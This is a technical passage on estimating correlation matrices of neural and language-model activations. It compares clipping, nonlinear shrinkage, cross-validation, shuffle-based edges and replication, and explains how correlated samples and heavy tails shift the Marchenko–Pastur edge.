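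The smoothing in step 5 uses isotonic regression, which finds the ordered sequence closest to the measurements in squared distance. The usual algorithm replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their average, and repeats this until no violations remain. Bartz imposes the order because a pattern with a larger sample eigenvalue should not be expected to have a smaller true variance. The idea is older than cross-validated shrinkage; *Nonparametric shrinkage estimation of high-dimensional variance component matrices* (2026) traces it to Charles Stein's early work on shrinkage and notes that the 2020 formula usually does not need it.

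Bartz found that holding out one sample at a time works badly, even though it leaves almost all the data for training. Suppose two patterns have nearly equal sample eigenvalues, so that a single sample can decide which ranks first. Removing a sample that is strong along the first pattern lowers that pattern's variance and can make it second. The held-out sample then counts towards the second pattern. A sample that is strong along the second pattern also counts towards the second, because removing it leaves the ranking unchanged. The weaker pattern's variance therefore comes out too high and the stronger one's too low. This is unlikely with ten folds, because a whole fold would have to be strong along the same pattern.

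Bartz tested the method on simulated Gaussian data with q = 1/3 and population eigenvalues of 1, 3 and 10. Ten-fold cross-validation with isotonic regression came so close to nonlinear shrinkage that the difference should be negligible in practice. Bartz offers no theoretical guarantee, and had to reimplement nonlinear shrinkage for the comparison because the original code was not public. Burda and Jarosz also found that isotonic regression on cross-validated eigenvalues was "very hard to beat". *Holdout cross-validation for large non-Gaussian covariance matrix estimation using Weingarten calculus* (2025) derives how the expected error of a single split into training and held-out samples depends on the size of the split, including for data with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

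Cross-validation is attractive for neural activations because it requires neither q nor an edge, but the held-out samples must be independent of the training samples. If neighbouring samples resemble each other and the analyst assigns them to folds at random, the held-out variance will be too high.

### Spectra with no gap

The example so far has had a few real patterns and otherwise pure noise. In this case, nonlinear shrinkage differs from clipping mainly in how it treats the outliers. The two methods differ more when the population eigenvalues decline gradually.

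Bun and colleagues test their estimator on such a spectrum, in which the i-th largest population eigenvalue is

ℓᵢ = 0.6 + 0.2√(N/i)

For 1,000 neurons, the largest eigenvalue is 6.9, the tenth is 2.6, the hundredth is 1.23 and the smallest is 0.8. There is no point at which signal ends and noise begins. Even if the simple detection threshold of 1.5 still applied, clipping would try to keep the 49th eigenvalue, 1.503, at full strength and treat the 50th, 1.494, as noise. In a simulation with 500 variables and 1,000 samples, the nonlinear estimates closely followed the oracle eigenvalues, except for the smallest ones, which they underestimated.

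Shrinkage can recover some information from the bulk here even though no bulk eigenvector resembles any single population eigenvector. Eigenvectors near the top of the bulk overlap slightly more with many of the stronger population eigenvectors. Each overlap is tiny, but together they raise the true variance along these bulk eigenvectors above average. Clipping discards this difference because it gives every bulk eigenvector the same eigenvalue.

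In the same spectrum, about 5% of the population eigenvalues are above 1.5 at any size, or about 49 patterns among 1,000 neurons and about 490 among 10,000. The usual theory of the detection threshold assumes that the number of patterns stays fixed as the number of neurons grows. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) analyses the case where the number of patterns grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Its model adds a signal of many equally strong patterns to a matrix of independent noise.

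Noise then spreads the patterns' eigenvalues into a continuous band instead of leaving them as isolated outliers. The patterns also change the shape of the noise band, so the Marchenko–Pastur law no longer describes it exactly. The two bands have a gap between them if the patterns are strong and merge if they are weak.

The strength needed to open a gap rises steeply with the number of patterns. Forner and colleagues show that the increase over the usual threshold is proportional to the cube root of the number of patterns per variable when this ratio is small. For q = 0.25, the leading term of their formula raises the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.7 with ten patterns among 1,000 neurons, and to almost 1.9 with fifty. Below these strengths, a cut at 2.25 may still fall inside the merged band, where it separates eigenvalues that differ only slightly. Forner and colleagues also consider a signal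 whose strengths follow a power law. The upper part of the sample spectrum then follows the power law too, so the structure is visible but there is no obvious place to cut.

### Estimating a matrix or listing its patterns

A user of clipping can reply that a better matrix still doesn't show which correlations are real, which was the original question. Shrinkage changes every eigenvalue and generally leaves every pair of neurons with a nonzero correlation. Unlike shrinkage, clipping provides a count and a list of the real patterns, if one accepts that its outliers are true factors.

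Minimising the total squared error can also distort the correlations of most interest. The true correlation within the broad group is 0.01. Clipping estimates it at about 0.009 on average, while the oracle eigenvalue gives about 0.0035. The lower value reduces the total error because it shrinks the errors on the other 494,550 pairs, whose true correlation is zero. The clipped estimate would be more useful to a neuroscientist who wants to know how strongly the group's members are correlated.

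The two methods are compatible when the spectrum has clear outliers. An analyst can use the upper edge to decide which patterns to report and the oracle eigenvalues to build the matrix. If an analyst does clip, Bun and colleagues recommend at least lowering the outlying eigenvalues. The case for combining the methods is weaker when the spectrum declines gradually, because the number of patterns reported then depends on where the analyst cuts.

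Neither method corrects the eigenvectors. In the example, even the oracle eigenvalue leaves about two-thirds of the error that would result from ignoring the group, and no other eigenvalue for the pattern would leave less. Ledoit and Wolf acknowledge that an estimator that keeps the sample eigenvectors cannot converge to the population matrix when N and T grow together. Getting better eigenvectors requires an assumption about the structure, such as that each pattern involves only a few neurons. Ledoit and Wolf avoid such assumptions because the data cannot confirm them.

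This limit especially affects small groups. The tight group of five neurons produces no outlier, so nonlinear shrinkage erases it, as clipping does. For the broad group, shrinkage changes the pattern's eigenvalue but not any neuron's weight, so it identifies the group's members no better than clipping does.

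## The case for shuffled or fresh data as the test

Clipping and the Ledoit–Péché formula both depend on q and assume independent samples. The case for shuffled or fresh data is that an analyst who doubts that assumption should measure the edge, when possible, instead of calculating it. Shuffling each neuron's activations separately leaves only chance correlations between neurons, so the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data shows how large an eigenvalue chance alone can produce. The analyst can also leave the data intact and check whether a correlation recurs in new data.

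### An edge from shuffled data

The oldest version of this idea is parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, two years before the Marchenko–Pastur law. Horn simulated independent variables with the same variances as the real ones. The version now in common use permutes the real data, as Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe. An edge at the 95th percentile takes five steps:

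1. Standardise the activations and compute the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix.
2. Reorder the T samples at random, with a different random order for each neuron.
3. Compute the correlation matrix of the shuffled activations and record its largest eigenvalue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The edge is the value that 5% of the recorded eigenvalues exceed.
5. Keep the real eigenvalues above this edge.

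Step 3 records only the largest eigenvalue of each shuffle because the 95th percentile of all the shuffled eigenvalues pooled together would be far too low a threshold. In the running example, with 1,000 unrelated neurons and 4,000 independent samples, that percentile is about 1.93, and 50 noise eigenvalues would exceed it.

Done correctly, the procedure gives an edge of about 2.258 for the example, the same value that the Tracy–Widom distribution gives for a 5% error rate. Dobriban and Owen's default needs less computation. It uses 19 shuffles and takes the highest value as the edge, which unrelated neurons exceed one time in 20. Horn compared the real eigenvalue with the average simulated one, which would accept a meaningless pattern in almost half of all data sets.

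Each neuron's samples need to be shuffled in their own random order. Applying the same order to all neurons leaves every correlation unchanged. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses this property, shuffling the words of a text to remove their order without changing the covariance matrix.

Dobriban's *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) gave the first rigorous explanation of why the method works. Permutation leaves independent noise statistically unchanged but breaks up a shared signal, so the shuffled data show the noise level. The proof assumes that there are many variables and that each pattern involves more than a few of them. It also covers only patterns whose eigenvalues clearly exceed the noise, so shuffling does not lower the detection threshold, and the tight group of five neurons remains hidden.

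The analyst can also use the same shuffles to set a cut-off for single pairs, by recording the largest correlation in each shuffle. In the example, the cut-off would be about 0.084, and around eight of the tight group's ten correlations would exceed it.

### When a strong pattern hides a weaker one

Shuffling keeps the variance that a strong pattern gives each neuron, so the shuffled edge is too high, like the edge from the uncorrected formula. In the earlier example of arousal, it is about 2.25 instead of 1.91. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing. To correct it, they subtract the strongest pattern from the data, recompute the edge and repeat.

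This remedy can go badly wrong, as Dobriban and Owen found with 9,730 genetic variants from 1,043 people in 51 populations. Ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 patterns, and the theoretical edge kept 122. Parallel analysis kept more because it compares, for example, the 200th real eigenvalue with the 200th shuffled one, which is below the edge. When they subtracted each pattern before testing the next, the edge kept falling until 1,042 patterns had passed, the most that 1,043 samples allow. A stricter rule, which keeps a pattern only if its eigenvector is accurate enough to be useful, kept four. Dobriban and Owen trusted this answer most, although they could see structure in at least the first eight patterns. Analysts who let the data set the edge evidently still have important choices to make.

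In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) argues that heavy tails also raise the shuffled edge. Jha therefore replaces each activation with its rank among that neuron's activations before shuffling, which limits the influence of extreme values.

### Three ways to shuffle

Permuting samples one by one destroys each neuron's pattern over time as well as its correlations with other neurons. In *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, Yuan and Shou (2024) warn that when successive samples resemble each other, the shuffled correlations tend to be too weak, which produces many false positives. Parallel analysis therefore has the same weakness as the Marchenko–Pastur edge, but two other shuffles avoid it.

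| Shuffle, done separately for each neuron | What each neuron keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Single samples | Its distribution of activations | All order in time |
| Circular shift | Its distribution and nearly all order in time | Its alignment with events and document boundaries |
| Whole documents | Its distribution and the order within each document | The order of the documents |

A circular shift slides each neuron's activity by its own random offset and moves whatever runs off the end back to the beginning. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) used 500 rounds of these shifts to set an edge and compared the results with those from the theoretical edge.

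A circular-shift test assumes that the activity is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If two unrelated neurons both become more active towards the end of a recording, most shifts misalign the two rises, so the original correlation looks exceptional. Each shift also joins the last sample to the first, which may create an artificial jump. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) therefore cautions that stationarity alone does not make the test exact.

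For a single pair, Yuan and Shou avoid the join. They cut r samples from each end of one series and slide the other past it by up to r steps in either direction. The p-value is B/(r + 1), where B is the number of the 2r + 1 alignments, including the original, that give a correlation at least as large as the original. They prove that the false-positive rate is correct as long as the shifted series is stationary. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) contains an equivalent rule.

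Language-model activations are not stationary. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in two models that the correlation between a token's activations and earlier ones depended on the token's position in the text, and that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position. Text for analysis also usually consists of separate documents joined end to end. A circular shift can place the opening of one document opposite the middle of another, so neurons that merely respond to openings would appear to be specially related.

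Shuffling whole documents suits text better. The analyst cuts the text into passages of equal length, each from the start of a different document, and gives each neuron its own random order of passages. Every activation keeps its position within the passage, so any correlation that arises only because two neurons respond to position remains in the shuffled data and raises the edge. Yuan and Shou recommend the same logic for repeated experiments, where a valid test compares correlations within trials with correlations between trials. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a related comparison for language-model features. It measures how often a feature is active in two adjacent chunks of one document and subtracts the rate for chunks from different documents.

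To shuffle a continuous recording, the analyst can cut it into blocks, which must be long enough that neighbouring ones are nearly independent. In an example from *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, successive samples have a correlation of 0.4 that decays geometrically, and blocks of ten samples suffice. Longer blocks leave fewer ways to rearrange the data, and *Multi-level block permutation* reports that this reduces statistical power somewhat.

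The choice of shuffle can change the conclusions. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Inference of the Encoding of Task States by Individual Neurons*, used four shuffles to test which of 692 mouse neurons preferred the open or closed parts of a maze, and found that the choice substantially affected which neurons qualified. The most reliable shuffle permuted the discrete events in each neuron's signal and then reapplied the slow decay of the calcium indicator. A circular shift, which preserves more of the original signal, did less well.

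### Shared inputs survive shuffling

Like the theoretical edge, these shuffles test only for chance correlations. If two neurons both respond to medical vocabulary, shuffling the documents misaligns their responses, so their original correlation counts as real.

An analyst who suspects a shared cause can preserve its effect in the shuffled data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes shuffling only within predefined blocks. If the blocks are subjects, such as medicine or law, each neuron's activity on medical documents is shuffled only among medical documents. Two neurons that are both more active on medical text remain so after the shuffle, so their correlation must exceed what the subject alone explains to pass the test. This works only for causes that the analyst has identified and labelled.

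### Checking on fresh samples

Replication is simpler than any of these shuffles. The analyst splits the samples into two halves, finds correlations in one half, and checks whether they also appear in the other.

With 2,000 samples in each half of the example, a chance correlation is typically about 0.022. Around 1,350 of the 499,500 pairs will exceed three standard deviations in the first half by chance, but only about two of those will do so again in the second half with the same sign. In the tight group, about nine of the ten correlations will exceed that threshold in both halves.

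Patterns can be checked the same way, by computing an eigenvector from the first half of the data and measuring the variance of the second half along it, as in the cross-validated estimate of the oracle eigenvalues. For the broad group of 100 neurons, the expected variance is 1.32. An eigenvector of pure noise would have a variance of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the pattern's variance is about ten standard deviations above the noise value.

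Halving the samples doubles q, which raises the detection threshold from 1.5 to 1.71, so a pattern with a population eigenvalue of 1.6 is no longer detectable. The halves must also be independent, as in cross-validation. For text, this means assigning each whole document to one half or the other.

### Matching neurons across models

In artificial networks, researchers can also replicate a finding by training a second network from different random starting weights and looking for the same neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five such networks on 100 million tokens and found that 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

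Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a similar test on 5 million tokens. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another network, then subtracted the highest correlation it reached after they randomly mixed that network's neurons together. Late in training, this difference exceeded 0.5 for 5.7% of neurons. The share depended heavily on the cut-off, rising to 11.3% at 0.4 and falling to 2.4% at 0.6.

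In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) study "Rosetta Neurons", which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. For language models, they run the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two models. Because the models may divide text into tokens differently, the researchers average the activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They then compute the Pearson correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. Instead of applying a fixed cut-off, they keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's most highly correlated neuron in the opposite model (mutual nearest neighbours).

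Keeping only mutual matches does not by itself rule out chance, because even a tiny correlation can be the highest available. Between two models with N neurons each, a pair is a mutual match if its correlation is the highest of the 2N − 1 that involve either neuron. If chance correlations were independent, about N/2 pairs would qualify.

Dravid and colleagues therefore shuffled the token positions of one model and repeated the matching. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, probably because a few neurons were the nearest neighbours of very many others. They also compared pairs of Pythia language models that differed only in random seed. One pair, with 98,304 neurons per model, had 106 matches before training and 5,178 after. Most matches between trained models are therefore not due to chance.

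A match shows that a neuron recurs, but not that its co-activation with another neuron does. To test a pair, an analyst would have to find both neurons' counterparts and measure the correlation between them. The test also needs new text, because if two topics happen to coincide in a sample of documents, neurons for those topics will be correlated in every model run on that sample.

### When artificial networks need denoising

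Running more text through a language model is usually easy, so sampling noise is often negligible. The table applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to four cases, treating tokens as independent.

| Data | Neurons (N) | Samples (T) | q | Upper edge | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, large text sample | 4,096 | 10 million | 0.0004 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Whole model, same sample | 1 million | 10 million | 0.1 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
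| One layer, one short document | 4,096 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| One layer, a context found in one token in 10,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

For a single layer and 10 million tokens, clipping has almost no noise to remove and could do harm. Strong patterns leave most of the other eigenvalues below one, and clipping would erase the differences among them, which are mostly real with this many samples.

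Noise matters more across a whole model. A typical chance correlation is still only 0.0003, and the largest among the 500 billion pairs would be about 0.002, so individual correlations are very accurate. But chance alone can produce a pattern with 1.73 times the variance of a single neuron. Keeping that ratio below 1.1 requires about 420 independent samples per neuron, or 1.7 million for the layer and 420 million for the whole model.

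Noise dominates in short documents and rare contexts. The 4,096 neurons form 8.4 million pairs, and with 1,000 samples of a rare context, about 23,000 of those pairs would have correlations more than three standard deviations from zero by chance. Analysts are also most likely to need denoising in these cases.

Tokens are not independent, so the table understates the noise. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. If 10 million tokens carried only as much information as 100,000 independent ones, the edge for the single layer would rise from 1.04 to about 1.45.

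### The reply from random-matrix theory

Shuffling takes a lot of computation for large networks. The correlation matrix of a million neurons has a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes at ordinary precision, and each shuffle requires a new eigenvalue calculation. Dobriban and Owen found that calculating the edge was 10 to 15 times faster than estimating it from 20 shuffles, and a calculated edge is the same every time. Demonstrating a p-value of 0.001 takes at least 999 shuffles, whereas the Tracy–Widom distribution gives the p-value directly.

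More data is not always available, either. A rare behaviour may occur only 1,000 times in all the text an analyst can process. Splitting those samples in half would raise the detection threshold for 4,096 neurons from 3.0 to 3.9. Shuffling and the theoretical edge avoid this because they both use every sample.

When the samples are independent, shuffling and theory give nearly the same answer. In Dobriban and Owen's simulations with 500 samples and 300 variables, both methods found the single planted pattern at about the same strength. Shuffling is most useful when the formula's assumptions are in doubt, and checking them takes few shuffles. In the running example, the largest shuffled eigenvalue varies by about 0.01, so five circular shifts of a stationary recording would be enough to show that similarity between neighbouring samples had moved the edge from 2.25 to 2.33.

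## What correlated samples do to the edge

Neighbouring samples resemble each other because a neuron's activity often outlasts a single sample. If a calcium indicator takes 300 milliseconds to fade, a neuron looks active for several frames after a single burst. A neuron in a language model that responds to medical text may stay active for much of an article. Ten consecutive samples from either neuron therefore carry much less information than ten independent ones.

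Suppose the activity of two unrelated neurons changes slowly. Each neuron spends long stretches above its average and long stretches below it, so the data contain only a limited number of these stretches. If a few of them happen to line up, the two neurons will look strongly correlated.

The size of the effect depends on each neuron's autocorrelation ρᵢ(k), the correlation between its own activations k samples apart. For two unrelated neurons i and j, the variance of the chance correlation is about

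(1/T) [1 + 2 Σₖ ρᵢ(k) ρⱼ(k)]

With independent samples the sum is zero, so the variance is the usual 1/T. If the two neurons have the same autocorrelation, every term in the sum is a square, so the variance is at least 1/T. It falls below 1/T only if the two autocorrelations tend to have opposite signs, which is unlikely among neurons that vary slowly. Ignoring the dependence therefore usually makes the nominal edge, calculated from T, too low, and chance correlations are mistaken for real ones.

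The table shows the true edge for the running example of 1,000 unrelated neurons and 4,000 samples when the correlation between samples falls by a constant factor with each step.

| Correlation between neighbouring samples | True upper edge | Independent samples with the same edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 4,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.34 | 3,560 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | 2,050 |
| 0.72 | 4.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 8.15 | 290 |

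At ten frames per second, the calcium indicator would produce a correlation of 0.72 between successive frames. About 117 of the 1,000 eigenvalues would then exceed the nominal edge of 2.25 by chance. Real patterns would also be harder to detect. The detection threshold would rise from 1.5 to about 2.17, so the broad group of 100 neurons, with a population eigenvalue of 1.99, would no longer produce an outlier.

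### A model with two correlation matrices

The usual model keeps the correlations between neurons separate from the correlations between samples:

Y = √C X √A

Here Y is the activation matrix, and X is a matrix of the same shape filled with independent Gaussian numbers. C is the population correlation matrix of the neurons. A is the T × T matrix of correlations between samples, including those from overlapping token windows or from scanner noise that neighbouring voxels share. The square root of a matrix is the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. Under this model, the covariance between neuron i on sample t and neuron j on sample s is CᵢⱼAₜₛ.

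Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, extended the Marchenko–Pastur theorem to independent series that share one autocorrelation. Burda and Jarosz use a more general equation that allows for real correlations between the variables too. It describes the sample spectrum by the function

m(z) = (1/N) Σₖ λₖ/(z − λₖ)

and the population spectrum by the same function of the population eigenvalues, m_C. For large matrices, the two are related by

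m(z) = m_C(Z), with Z = z S_A(qm)/(1 + qm)

The sample spectrum at z matches the population spectrum at a different point Z, and q and the dependence between samples determine the distance between the two points. The dependence enters through S_A, a function of the eigenvalues of A. When the samples are independent, S_A equals 1 and the equation reduces to Marchenko and Pastur's original result.

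For unrelated neurons whose autocorrelation decays exponentially, as e^(−k/τ), the equation becomes

z = q(1 + m) [γ + √(γ² − 1 + 1/(qm)²)], with γ = coth(1/τ)

The upper edge is the smallest value of z over all positive m. It approaches (1 + √q)² as τ approaches zero.

Burda and Jarosz also derive the matching shrinkage formula. With u = qm(λ), which is a complex number inside the bulk, and χ(u) = u S_A(u)/(1 + u), the oracle eigenvalue is

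ξ(λ) = λ Im χ(u) / Im u

where Im denotes the imaginary part. For independent samples this is the Ledoit–Péché formula. Both results require A, which the analyst has to estimate.

### Effective sample size is not one number

As a shortcut, an analyst can keep the ordinary formulas and replace T with an effective sample size, but the right size depends on which quantity needs to be accurate. The next table is for 500 unrelated neurons, 1,000 samples and an exponential decay with τ = 3, for which the true upper edge is 6.04.

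| Basis for the effective sample size | Size | Upper edge it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations ignored | 1,000 | 2.91 |
| Burda and Jarosz's fit | 426 | 4.34 |
| Variance of a pairwise correlation | 322 | 5.05 |
| The rule T(1 − e^(−1/τ)) | 283 | 5.42 |
| The upper edge itself | 236 | 6.04 |
| Variance of one neuron's average | 165 | 7.51 |

The pairwise figure comes from the variance formula above. Burda and Jarosz quote the rule in the fourth row, which is roughly T/τ when τ is long. They got their own figure of 426 from simulated data with real correlations, by looking for the sample size that made the Ledoit–Péché formula work best across the whole spectrum. They did not intend it to locate the edge, and an analyst who used it that way would still accept many chance patterns.

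The effective size for the edge depends on the number of neurons per sample. It approaches the pairwise value of 322 when there are very few and 165 when there are very many. With more neurons, the top eigenvector can better isolate the slowest fluctuations, which provide the fewest independent observations. Using the effective size from a small set of neurons will therefore put the edge too low for a larger set from the same recording.

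### How much the correction helps

Burda and Jarosz tested several ways of cleaning a matrix on simulated data with 500 variables and 1,000 samples. They knew the population matrix, so they could measure the squared error left after cleaning as a percentage of the error in the raw sample matrix.

The first example used Gaussian data, with correlations between samples that decayed exponentially (τ = 3). Half of the population eigenvalues were 1 and half were 3. The second example kept these eigenvalues but drew the data from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Each sample was correlated only with its immediate neighbours, at about 0.45. The third example had even heavier tails (three degrees of freedom) and population eigenvalues that formed a smooth band. The correlation between neighbouring samples was about 0.68 and decayed for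 samples further apart.

| Method | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledoit–Péché, correlations ignored | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| Ledoit–Péché, fitted effective size | 33% | 26% | 37% |
| Shrinkage with a fitted model of A | 12% | 24% | 27% |
| Cross-validation with isotonic regression | 12% | 22% | 34% |

The fitted effective sizes were 426, 811 and 565. In the first example, correcting with the effective size removed only about half of the avoidable error. Unlike the formula with A, a single number cannot reproduce the shape of the spectrum. In the second example, where the dependence was weakest, all the corrections performed about equally well. This included the fitted model, even though it assumed an exponential decay that the data did not have.

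Modelling the dependence clearly beat cross-validation only in the third example. The model there had three parameters and belonged to the same family as the process that generated the data, an advantage that someone analysing real neurons would not have. The second and third examples change the tails and the dependence together, so they do not show how much of the remaining error comes from each. Burda and Jarosz report no error bars.

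Cross-validation did well here partly because Burda and Jarosz kept the samples in order. They computed eigenvectors from a window of 1,000 consecutive samples, measured the variance along those eigenvectors in the next 50, and moved both windows forward, for ten rounds. This uses 500 samples beyond the original 1,000, which gives the method a small advantage over the uncorrected formula. They also used the cross-validated eigenvalues to fit the effective sizes and the models of A, since the true matrix would be unknown in practice.

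Held-out samples that resemble the training samples are also misleading in regression. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses this case with the same two-matrix model and calculates how much test points close to the training data exaggerate a model's long-term accuracy. It also shows that generalised cross-validation, which predicts the error on new data from the error on the training data, fails when samples are correlated. In the paper's simulation with strong correlations, one earlier correction for this dependence underestimated the error and another overestimated it. For neural activations, a sensible precaution is to leave a gap between the training and test windows that is longer than the slowest neuron's correlation time.

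### When neurons differ in how long they stay active

The two-matrix model has a single A, so it assumes that every neuron has the same autocorrelation. Burda and Jarosz call this assumption crucial and suggest a more general model as future work. The assumption is more plausible for stock returns than for language models, in which some neurons may respond to a single word and others to the subject of a whole document.

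*Priors in Time* does not settle the matter, because Lubana and colleagues measured similarity between entire activation vectors, which averages over all the units in a layer. They also report that 500 earlier tokens explain up to 80% of the variance, but that figure should be compared with chance. In the smaller of their two models, the vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 unrelated vectors would explain about 22%. The two-matrix model does allow the dependence between tokens to change with position, because A can be any correlation matrix. If the text consists of equal-length passages from different documents, A is one block repeated along the diagonal, and the analyst can estimate that block by averaging over passages.

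*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They studied a sparse autoencoder's features, which are directions in a model's activations that are each active on only a few tokens. Whenever a feature was active, they measured how much of the extra signal along its direction remained some number of tokens later. In natural documents, the median fell as a power of the distance with an exponent of about 0.32, so it roughly halved with each tenfold increase in distance. When they joined sentences from different documents, the exponent was about 0.9. Most of the long-range persistence therefore came from the document's continuity.

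Autocorrelation that decays as a power law can add far more noise than autocorrelation that decays exponentially. Suppose a neuron's autocorrelation is 0.5 between neighbouring tokens. If it then decays exponentially, the noise in pairwise correlations is the same as with 60% as many independent tokens. If it instead falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.32 through documents of 1,000 tokens, the noise is the same as with about 8% as many. Measuring only the correlation between neighbouring tokens would not distinguish these cases. *Eigenvalue distribution of large sample covariance matrices of linear processes* (2012) extends the theory to some processes with such slow decay, so slow decay does not by itself prevent the theory from being used.

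Variation between features is a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues trained autoencoders in which each feature carries a learned fraction of its activity from one token to the next. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the median feature retained about 13% per token, but the top 5% retained more than 44%. When they forced all features to share one value, it settled at about 4%, which almost completely hid the minority of features that decay slowly. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for cosmology retained 92% per token, while one for the word "In" at the start of a sentence retained almost nothing. Luo and colleagues conclude that "no single, shared treatment of persistence fits every feature".

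These fractions are not autocorrelations, and they probably understate the persistence of slow features, which can also become active again while the subject lasts. Features also differ from neurons, and one neuron may respond to both fast and slow features. But the differences between fast and slow features seem too large to average out entirely. They may matter more in larger models, since the median fraction rose from about 13% in Pythia-160M to 34% in Pythia-12B.

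### Fast and slow neurons in one matrix

In an extreme version of the running example, 900 of the 1,000 neurons respond to single tokens, with activations that are independent from token to token, and the other 100 each hold one value throughout a document. The 4,000 tokens come from 40 documents of 100 tokens each, and all the neurons are unrelated to each other. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes a similar division in text between variables that stay nearly constant through a sequence and variables that are specific to a token.

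The variance formula gives the usual 1/4,000 for any pair that includes a fast neuron. For two slow neurons it gives 1/40, because each has only 40 independent values, so their chance correlations are typically 0.16 instead of 0.016. Both neurons are slow in only 1% of the pairs, so averaging the variance over all pairs gives an effective sample size of about 2,010 and an edge of 2.91.

The edge of 2.91 is wrong for both kinds of neuron. Around 17 chance patterns have eigenvalues above it, and the largest is typically about 6.5. Nearly all the weight in these patterns falls on the slow neurons. An analyst would see neurons that respond to document subjects rising and falling together across the text, and could easily mistake them for meaningful topic clusters. A real group of 100 fast neurons with the same correlations as the earlier broad group would have a sample eigenvalue of about 2.4.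 This is above the edge of 2.17 for the fast neurons alone, so the group is detectable, but clipping at 2.91 would discard it.

Theory can handle neurons with different autocorrelations if those autocorrelations are known. *On the Marčenko-Pastur law for linear time series* (2013) covers processes in which different patterns may have different time courses, and independent neurons with different autocorrelations are a special case. The problem is harder when the autocorrelations are unknown. Loubaton, Rosuel and Vallet (2025) write in *Correlation tests and sample spectral coherence matrix in the high-dimensional regime* that only three earlier papers had addressed testing many series for independence when each has its own unknown autocorrelation.

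Their solution is to work one frequency band at a time. A Fourier transform splits each neuron's activity into slow and fast oscillations. Within a narrow band, a neuron's oscillations all have about the same strength, and their Fourier coefficients behave almost like independent samples. Standardising within the band removes differences in strength between neurons, and the resulting correlation matrix is called the coherence matrix. Loubaton and Rosuel (2020), in *Properties of linear spectral statistics of frequency-smoothed estimated spectral coherence matrix*, proved that for independent Gaussian series its eigenvalues follow the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, even if every series has a different autocorrelation. The 2025 paper adds tests that combine the bands and have a known false-positive rate.

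Working in frequency bands requires a much larger sample. The ratio that sets the edge is now N/B, where B is the number of frequencies in a band, and B must be far smaller than T for the band to be narrow. Keeping the ratio at 0.25 for 1,000 neurons requires 4,000 frequencies per band. Real-valued data have half as many distinct frequencies as samples, so 400,000 samples provide only about 50 bands. The approximation is also least accurate where a neuron's strength changes steeply with frequency. For neurons that track documents, this happens at the lowest frequencies, where most of their activity lies. The theory also assumes stationary Gaussian series, which language-model activations are not.

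Shuffling whole documents separately for each neuron needs none of these assumptions. In the example, it would put the edge at about 7, which controls the false positives but still hides the real group of fast neurons. A better approach is to split the neurons into fast and slow sets, based on how long they stay active, and shuffle each set separately. The edge is then about 2.2 for the fast neurons, low enough to reveal the group, and just under 7 for the slow ones. This split can miss a pattern that spans both sets, so the analyst would still need to test the full matrix against its own, higher edge.

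## What sparse and heavy-tailed activations do to the edge

The upper edge can be wrong even when every sample is independent. The Marchenko–Pastur law does not require Gaussian data, but this property, known as universality, holds less reliably for the largest eigenvalue than for the bulk. Neurons that are silent on almost every sample, or a single token on which every neuron has an extreme activation, can push an eigenvalue above the edge even when no two neurons are correlated in the population.

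### How far universality extends

Whether universality holds depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an activation beyond t standard deviations falls as t grows. The table gives the conditions for independent, identically distributed activations.

| Result | What the tail must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The bulk follows the Marchenko–Pastur law | Finite variance |
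| The largest covariance eigenvalue converges to the edge | Finite fourth moment |
| The largest covariance eigenvalue follows the Tracy–Widom distribution | Probability falls faster than 1/t⁴ |
| The largest correlation eigenvalue converges to the edge, for q below 1 | Probability falls faster than 1/t³ |

In *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, Ding and Yang (2016) prove that the Tracy–Widom distribution holds if and only if the third condition does. The last condition comes from *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

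Correlation matrices tolerate heavier tails than covariance matrices because standardisation limits the effect of any single activation. In a covariance matrix, one enormous activation can produce an outlier eigenvalue by inflating its neuron's variance. In a correlation matrix, every neuron has variance one, so an outlier requires several neurons to have enormous activations on the same sample.

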